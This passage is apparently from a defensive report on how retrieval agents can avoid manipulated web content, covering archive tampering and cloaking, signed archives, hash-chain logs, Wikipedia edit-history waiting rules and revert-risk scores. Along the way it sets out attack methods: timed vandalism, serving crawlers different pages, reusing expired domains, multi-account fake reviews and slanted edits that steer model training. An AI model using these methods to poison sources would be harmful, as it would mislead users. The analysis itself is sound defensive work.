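A public web archive can hold a copy independently of both the publisher and the developer, but the publisher may still be able to change what the archive displays. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) submitted their own pages to eight public archives and then tried to manipulate how those pages appeared. All eight archives were open to some form of manipulation, and at seven of them a publisher could alter a page's appearance after the archive had stored it.

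The stored file did not change, but when somebody opened the archived page, code in the file loaded newer material from the publisher's server or from a later entry in the same archive. An agent that operates a browser would see the new material. A simple tool that extracts text without running the code would presumably get the original wording.

This attack requires the publisher to plant the code before the archive makes its copy, so copies of an honest site from before its domain lapsed should be safe from it. They may still be vulnerable in another way. Kirchner and colleagues cite earlier research by Ada Lerner and others, who found that some pages in the Internet Archive still loaded parts from the live web, including from expired domains. Anyone who registered such a domain could change what readers of the old page saw. *Rewriting History* (2017), from the University of Washington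 Security Lab, shows a demonstration in which a 2011 snapshot temporarily displayed content from 2017.

A publisher can also deceive an archive while the page is being copied. Three of the eight services each made all their visits from a single IP address, so a website could easily recognise them and serve them a page that ordinary visitors never saw. The archive would then preserve that page.

Kirchner and colleagues reported the problems to the archives in April 2025. Perma.cc, which Harvard's Library Innovation Lab runs, has since released several fixes, so the results may no longer describe every service accurately.

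### The operator of archive.today

Archive.today was the only service in the study that prevented publishers from changing captured pages, because it removes all active code. A few months after the study appeared, Wikipedia editors found evidence that Archive.today's operator had altered stored pages.

The operator of archive.today was in a dispute with a blogger. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that the site had used its visitors' browsers to flood the blog with traffic. On 18 February 2026, evidence emerged that the operator had also replaced an alias of their own with the blogger's name in some archived pages. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* also reports the alterations.

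English Wikipedia, which had cited the archive almost 690,000 times, decided two days later to stop using it and remove the links. Editors who objected pointed out that many of the sources survived only there. One also argued, correctly, that a single case did not show that the operator tampered with pages in general. But without independent hashes or second copies, editors have no easy way to check the other archived pages.

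Honest archives can also become hard to use. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (Aturban, Nelson and Weigle, 2021) tracked stored pages at 17 archives for 14 months. Four of the archives changed their web addresses without giving software a way to find the new ones. This affected 537 of the 1,981 pages sampled from those four, and the researchers never found 20 of those 537.

Libraries use a system called LOCKSS to reduce their dependence on any single keeper. Many institutions hold copies, compare them and repair any that differ. According to DSHR's Blog (2017), LOCKSS's designers wanted to make it as hard as possible for even a powerful attacker to change the preserved content. A developer could apply the idea on a small scale by saving a page's text at the review and asking a public archive to store the page. If the two copies later differed, somebody would know to investigate.

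### Signed copies

A digital signature lets anyone check who made a copy and whether it has changed since. *WACZ Signing and Verification* (Kreymer, Cushman and Summers) describes a method for WACZ, a file format for stored web pages. The software lists the hashes of all the files in the package, and the person or organisation making the copy signs a hash of that list. A separate timestamp service then signs the signature. Anyone checking the package confirms that its stated creation date is within ten minutes of the timestamp, which prevents a forger from backdating it.

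Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* describes using the WACZ format for journalism and legal evidence. In one experiment, reported in Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023), Starling Lab signed a copy of a tweet that appeared in an Associated Press article. Readers could check when the lab had made the copy even if the tweet's author later deleted the original.

A signature does not prove that the website served the page. Kreymer and colleagues explain that an ordinary encrypted web connection leaves a visitor with no proof of this to show anyone else. A dishonest archivist could therefore invent a page and sign it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly notes that a valid signature on a photograph cannot establish that the scene is true.

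The signing method can also depend on who owns a domain, because it may identify the signer by the domain's certificate. If an archive's domain lapsed, a new owner could get a certificate for it and sign new copies under the old name. The timestamps would at least show that those copies were recent.

### Public logs of page copies

Carlini and colleagues suggest recording datasets in public logs modelled on the certificate transparency logs mentioned earlier. Each entry would contain an image's address, caption and hash. This would prevent a dishonest maintainer from quietly giving different users different versions of the dataset. A similar log for web pages could record each page's address, hash and time.

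Such a log is useful only if its operator cannot secretly rewrite it. Rosenberg, in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, explains one method, called a hash chain. If the entries are e₁, e₂ and e₃, the operator computes

c₁ = H(e₁), c₂ = H(c₁, e₂), c₃ = H(c₂, e₃)

Altering e₁ changes c₁, which changes c₂ and then c₃, so anyone who saved the original c₃ can detect the alteration. An operator could still recalculate the whole chain and show it to people who had never seen the old one. Independent organisations called witnesses guard against this. They save the latest value and sign a new one only after checking that it extends the old chain.

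Rosenberg's method is part of WAICT, a project to log the code of web applications, mainly to stop sites such as encrypted messaging services from secretly sending altered code to selected users. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (May 2026) described an unfinished version that people could switch on in a test edition of Firefox. Meta's Code Verify, a narrower system, dates from 2022. According to WAICT's 2026 presentation, Code Verify compares the code of services such as WhatsApp with published hashes, and Cloudflare acts as an independent auditor.

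These systems protect program code, not the text of articles. Some proposals come closer to what a retrieval agent needs. *A Login Page Transparency and Visual Similarity Based Zero Day Phishing Defense* (2025) describes a log that signs the time together with hashes of a page's text and its address, though its aim is to expose fake login pages. *The Synchronic Web* (2023) proposes a shared record in which publishers could commit to their content at a particular time.

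A page log could expose some cloaking, because an agent could reject any text whose hash was not in the log. But a site could log both the accurate and the false version. Rosenberg acknowledges this problem and wants to limit how many versions of a site are valid at once, so that auditors can inspect them all.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses the certificate system mathematically and finds that its transparency guarantee holds only if log operators are honest, and only after the delay that the system allows for adding new entries.

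A log would not stop the buyer of an expired domain from publishing false text. In Rosenberg's design, a site joins by proving it controls its domain, which a buyer can do as easily as the original owner could. The log would still help an investigator by showing when the pages changed.

### Which sources to pin

Pinning works best for documents that publishers issue in numbered or dated versions, such as technical standards, statutes and research papers. An old version of a statute may even be the correct one. A question about a 2019 contract may depend on the statute as it stood that year, and the live page might show only the amended text.

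These documents can still lose their standing even if their text doesn't change. A legislature may repeal a statute, a standards body may replace a standard, and a journal may retract a paper. So the agent should read the pinned text but look up the document's current status separately.

Pinning is a poor choice for news, prices and safety warnings, because users often need the latest change. It also works badly for documentation of online services. For example, Claude gave the wrong limit for Slack tables because it relied on an apparently outdated copy. Forum threads also lose value when pinned, because a later reply may correct an earlier one.

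A developer could reasonably pin a Wikipedia article about a medieval battle for a year, ideally at a revision that has already passed review, but a pinned copy of an article about an election campaign might be out of date by the evening.

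## Checking a page's edit history and waiting before trusting a change

Wikipedia keeps every revision of an article, with the time and editor of each. Developers can use this history to choose which revision to pin, and an agent reading the live page can use it to see how long a sentence has been there. Both can also check who changed a passage and whether the change has survived review. The simplest approach is to wait before trusting a new edit, because editors remove most of the bad edits they notice within a day.

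### Finding when a sentence arrived

The check works on one sentence at a time:

1. The software fetches the article's list of revisions, newest first.
2. It looks back through them until it reaches one that lacks the sentence. The sentence entered in the next revision after that.
3. If the sentence has stood for at least a chosen period T, the agent may use it.
4. If not, the software gives the agent the newest revision whose text did last for T, or passes on the current sentence marked as recent.

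The comparison has to be exact, so that a sentence with one changed digit counts as new. In this invented example, an agent reads an article about a dam at noon on 20 June, and T is seven days.

| Revision | Saved | Change | Opening year given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March 2024 | Adds a map | 1931 |
| B | 11 June, 09:00 | Adds a sentence on repairs | 1931 |
| C | 18 June, 14:00 | Changes the year | 1913 |
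| D | 19 June, 10:00 | Corrects a spelling elsewhere | 1913 |

The page has given the year as 1913 for only 46 hours, so that change fails the check. Revision B lasted seven days and five hours before revision C replaced it. The software can therefore give the agent either revision B, or revision D with a note that the year changed two days ago.

Checking only the latest edit would be less safe, because the software would find a harmless spelling correction and miss the changed year. Using whatever version was live exactly a week ago would also be less safe, since that version could contain vandalism that somebody removed a minute later.

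Tracking single sentences is practical on a fairly large scale. In *Decoding revision mechanisms in Wikipedia*, Zhang (2025) reconstructed the histories of 76,525 sentences from 537 articles related to climate change, covering 140,593 revisions.

### Random copying and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways for Wikipedia to protect its snapshots from timed edits. The first is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker would then no longer know when to edit, and a false sentence that lasted 2.5 hours, the researchers' average, would usually disappear before the copying or appear after it. The share of articles protected is

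1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 89.5%

That average is probably too low, for the reasons given earlier. If bad edits lasted five hours on average, random copying would protect 79% of articles.

The remaining 10.5% is not comparable to the 6.5% success rate with no defence, because the 6.5% was a deliberately low estimate.

The second proposal is to hold the snapshot for a while before releasing it, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Corrections from anyone else would be ignored, because an attacker could otherwise use the holding period to delete good text. Going by the reversal times reported earlier, holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, a fivefold reduction in the vandalism that survives.

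A developer could do much the same without Wikipedia's help by downloading a snapshot, waiting a week, checking each article's later edits, and dropping any passage that an established editor had since removed.

### The edits that nobody reversed

The 50% and 90% leave out false text that nobody ever reversed, so they overstate what waiting achieves. Suppose that editors never reverse a share u of all false edits, and that F(T) is the share of the others that they reverse within time T. Waiting then catches

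(1 − u) × F(T)

If u is zero, the result is the fivefold reduction above. If editors miss half of all false edits, they catch 25% within five minutes and 45% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes then cuts the surviving false text from 75% to 55%, a reduction of only about a quarter.

Estimating u requires planting false statements and counting the ones editors miss. P.D. Magnus did this on a small scale in 2008 by adding minor "fibs" to biographies of philosophers. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008), editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours and marked some others as needing a citation. The median response time was two and a quarter hours, and about twice that for less prominent articles.

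So between half and two-thirds of these plausible falsehoods would have passed a two-day wait. Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results". He admits his method was crude, and philosophers' biographies may not be typical. But for small, plausible errors his results are a better guide than the 90% figure, because he knew about every false statement, including the ones nobody caught.

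### How long to wait

A longer wait catches more bad edits, but each extra day catches fewer than the one before. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 hoaxes that English Wikipedia editors had found and deleted. Each hoax was an article about something that did not exist. They measured how long each article survived after a volunteer first checked it.

| Time since the first check | Hoaxes not yet flagged |
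|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 1 day | 8% |
| 1 week | 6% |
| 1 month | 4% |
| 1 year | about 1% |

A hoax that had lasted a day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Extending the wait from a day to a month would therefore halve the number of surviving hoaxes, but it would also delay genuine new articles thirty times as long. Age is weak evidence on its own because the hoaxes that get past the first readers tend to be hard to spot.

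These figures also leave out hoaxes that nobody found. They are probably too optimistic for false sentences in real articles, since volunteers systematically check new articles but may never look closely at a changed date. Even a careful review can fail. Editors gave "good article" status to an article on an invented "Bicholim conflict", and it kept that status for five years.

The history contains clues besides age. Established users write most legitimate new articles, while hoaxes tend to come from accounts created for the purpose. Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax beside a real article and didn't let them look anything up. The participants picked out the hoax 66% of the time, while a classifier that also used the author's record and mentions in other articles did so 86% of the time. *HOAXPEDIA* (2024) likewise reports better classification from edit histories than from the text.

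### Stoner's championship

The paragraph about the invented 6 Nimmt! championship stayed on the page long enough that a check based on age alone would have accepted it, even with a required wait of a year.

Stoner suggests looking for three signs together: the text was added recently, it cites a single outside source, and that source's domain is about as new as the edit. This check would have caught his own paragraph in early 2025, but it would have missed it a year later because the edit would no longer have been recent.

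The other two warning signs do not fade with time. The whole paragraph had one source, and the gap between the domain's registration and the edit never changes. Software that compared those two dates with each other, instead of with the current date, could still have flagged the paragraph in 2026.

Nobody has measured how often these signs would flag legitimate text. Many true statements on Wikipedia cite one source, and a new festival or company will have a new website. An attacker could also pass the date test by buying an old domain at auction and citing it. The signs are a reason to look for a second, independent source, and in Stoner's case there was none.

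Another approach is to judge a source by its record across Wikipedia. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) describes a model that uses editing activity to predict which cited domains are reliable. Its macro-F1 score was about 0.80 in English and other large languages, 0.65 in medium-sized ones, and variable in small ones. A domain cited in one article has almost no record, and that would itself be useful to know about 6nimmt.com. But the record belongs to the domain name, so a newspaper's expired domain would presumably keep its good score until editors noticed the new owner.

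### Review before publication

Some Wikipedia editions already use a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds back edits from new users and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer approves them. In the meantime, readers see the last approved version, as would an agent that reads the page as an ordinary visitor.

In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) compared 17 Wikipedia editions in the year before and the year after each adopted prepublication moderation. The number of edits that became visible and were later reversed fell by 1.27 standard deviations for all editors together and by nearly 1.8 for people without accounts, which is large compared with the editions' normal monthly variation. They found little sign that the system drove contributors away.

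This study, too, measures reversed edits, so it would not count a false sentence as a failure if reviewers approved it and nobody later removed it. Reviewers look mainly for vandalism and obvious mistakes. Trusted users also skip the queue, and a patient attacker could become one, because German Wikipedia automatically grants that status to account holders with at least 300 edits and 30 edit comments.

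How long an edit waits for review depends on how many volunteers can review it. German Wikipedia had 19,994 users who could review edits, and the median delay for edits by people without accounts was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the delay was more than 13 days.

Most Wikipedia editions do not have the system. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations in 2017 because of technical problems and staffing costs. English Wikipedia uses a similar system, Pending Changes, on a much smaller scale.

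### Scores for the risk of reversal

Wikimedia also has models that estimate how likely editors are to reverse a given edit. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, trained one on six months of edits in 47 languages and tested it on the following week. The model scored a reversed edit higher than a kept one 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the older system.

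Editors reverse only about 7% of edits, so most of the edits the model flags would be ones that editors kept. Out of 1,000 edits, editors would reverse about 70. To find 52 of those, the model would have to flag roughly 190 edits, including about 135 that editors kept. A retrieval agent can tolerate these false alarms better than a volunteer can, since it only has to fall back on the older text. The model took a median of one second to score an edit.

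The larger problem is that the model was trained on past reversals, so it predicts which edits other editors will notice and object to, not which are false. Its most influential input is whether the person was logged in. Flagging everyone who was not would have scored 75% on the same test. If an established account changed a date in a tidy sentence, the model would probably give the edit a low score.

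A simpler model covers more than 250 Wikipedia editions. It uses the age and record of the account and changes in features such as the number of references, images and links, according to Wikimedia's draft description, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*. Changing a date from 1931 to 1913 affects none of those article features. The draft gives no accuracy figures.

Some editions can let a tool called Automoderator reverse high-scoring edits without waiting for a person. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that about 1% of the tool's reversals are mistakes at the threshold it considered. That estimate does not measure how many bad edits the tool leaves in place.

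In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) studied the Wikipedia pages of American politicians during the 2024 election, which are some of the most closely watched on the site. They found that editors quickly reversed edits that a model rated as high-risk, but problematic edits with lower ratings could last much longer.

### Signals for companies that reuse Wikipedia

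Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's data service for companies, sends customers the latest edit's risk score with each article, along with the editor's record, the number of people watching the page, any restrictions on who may edit it, and a score for the risk posed by the article's references. The service's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests using the edit's risk score to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next one.

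The service's example shows why a developer should not treat the score as conclusive. An editor with 1,632 edits tried to simplify one cell of a summary table in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The model gave the edit a 72% chance of being reversed, although the edit's description suggested routine tidying.

Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* states that the signals do not measure accuracy, truth or quality. The guide, which is written for companies, adds that trust in an edit can grow only over several revisions, even if the editor is trusted. No published test appears to have measured how many false statements a retrieval agent would avoid by using these signals.

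### Quiet pages and small languages

A week without a reversal is some evidence that an edit is sound if hundreds of people watch the page, but on a page about an old card game, it may only be because nobody looked. The waiting period T should therefore be longer for pages with few watchers. Alternatively, the software could drop the waiting period and require that an established editor has worked on the same paragraph since the change.

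Even waiting years may not be enough for specialised subjects. According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, editors took a median of 228 days to correct citations of retracted papers in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and more than seven in the life sciences. Many of the citations were on specialised pages.

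Wikipedia editions in small languages have the same weakness throughout. In the training data of Trokhymovych and colleagues, editors reversed 27% of edits on Hindi Wikipedia but only 1% on the Esperanto edition. Esperanto speakers may make unusually good edits, or fewer people may be checking them, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Sometimes a Wikipedia edition's own editors are the problem. In August 2025, the committee that enforces Wikimedia's code of conduct declared a "systemic failure" on Uzbek Wikipedia (The Signpost, 2025). An agent that trusts a change because nobody on such an edition has reverted it is relying on reviewers the committee has faulted. For these languages, a developer would do better to require a source outside Wikipedia than to extend the wait.

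### Attackers with several accounts

The 89.5% figure for random copying assumes that the attacker does not restore the false text after someone removes it. An attacker with many accounts can keep restoring it. Using separate accounts also weakens one of the editors' best methods, which is to check a user's other changes after catching one bad edit.

The sentence check resists repeated edits if every removal restarts the clock, because false text must then stay on the page for all of T without a break. But an attacker could use the same rule to suppress a true sentence by deleting it once a week, which would keep it permanently "recent" even if editors restored it within minutes. To avoid this, software can let a sentence keep its earlier age when an established editor restores it, and mark a sentence as disputed if people keep removing it.

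An attacker can also use extra accounts to fake a review. If the software counts how many later edits a sentence has survived, the attacker can make five trivial corrections from five accounts. Kumar and colleagues found that anonymous users often mentioned a hoax's subject in other articles shortly before the hoax appeared, and suspected that these users were the hoaxers.

### True updates that have to wait

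Editors reverse about 7% of edits, so a fixed wait delays about 13 edits they would keep for every one they would reject. Most of those delays do no harm, but urgent news, such as a regulator's withdrawal of a medicine, would reach the agent late, as it would with a pinned copy.

The check also favours old errors over new corrections. When an editor removes a years-old claim based on a withdrawn paper, a strict rule would still give the agent the false claim because the correction is recent. Another week adds little to the total exposure of a claim that has stood for seven years, but the agent would be repeating an error that Wikipedia had already fixed.

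One remedy is to make the agent wait before trusting a new claim. If a recent edit removed or contradicted an old claim, however, the agent would immediately stop relying on that claim until it had checked elsewhere. A vandal could exploit this to make the agent withhold a true answer, but that usually does less damage than making it state a false one.

Marking a sentence as recent is generally better than hiding it, because the agent can then look for the regulator's own announcement. The agent could use Wikimedia Enterprise's label for breaking news to decide when to look. For a fact such as the opening year of a dam, the older text is nearly always good enough.

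### Edits that follow the rules

Even an accurate edit can change what an AI system says. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, adds accurate material on animal welfare to relevant articles, including those on McDonald's and the African Development Bank. By June 2026 the group had made 125 edits to 115 articles, and researchers had used those edits in three experiments on small language models.

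In the first experiment, the researchers paired 36 of the group's passages, each with another section of the same article. They then estimated which passages would push a model's training in the same direction as a given question. For questions about animal welfare, the group's passages filled 68% of the top five places, against the 50% expected by chance. For general questions about the same organisations, such as how many shops Aldi has, the group's passages did no better than chance.

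In the second, the researchers trained a model on 118 of the edited texts and 118 unrelated Wikipedia articles, then estimated how leaving out each document would change the model's predictions. In each of five runs, the ten most influential documents for welfare questions were all edited ones. The third compared a model trained only on the welfare texts with one trained only on the unrelated articles. Each predicted its own kind of text better than the original model did, and hardly differed from it on the other kind.

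It is unsurprising that the models learned something from the texts they trained on. The experiments measured how well models predicted text, not what a chatbot would tell a user, and in two of the experiments the edits made up half or all of the training material. The researchers argue that the group's edits have already influenced the leading models, but they are extrapolating from models with one billion and eight billion parameters. A retrieval agent is exposed to the edits more directly, because it reads the added section whenever it opens the article, but the study did not test one.

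If the edits are accurate and well sourced, an edit-history check will pass them, and it should. They improve the answer to a question about Aldi's animal welfare policy. But when someone asks a general question about a company, a long section on one subject can make that subject seem more important than it is. A company's publicists could use the same method to add true but flattering details.

This kind of manipulation may be more common than outright falsehood on some pages. Formisano and colleagues examined more than 1,700 edits to politicians' articles by hand. Only about 1% contained overt misinformation, and those cases more often involved biased language than factual errors.

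Edit histories could help reveal a campaign, since the same accounts would be adding similar sections to dozens of articles. But an agent could not use them to judge how much space the subject deserves. For a company profile, the agent could compare how much space the Wikipedia article and several independent profiles give the subject, and give it less room if the independent profiles barely mention it.
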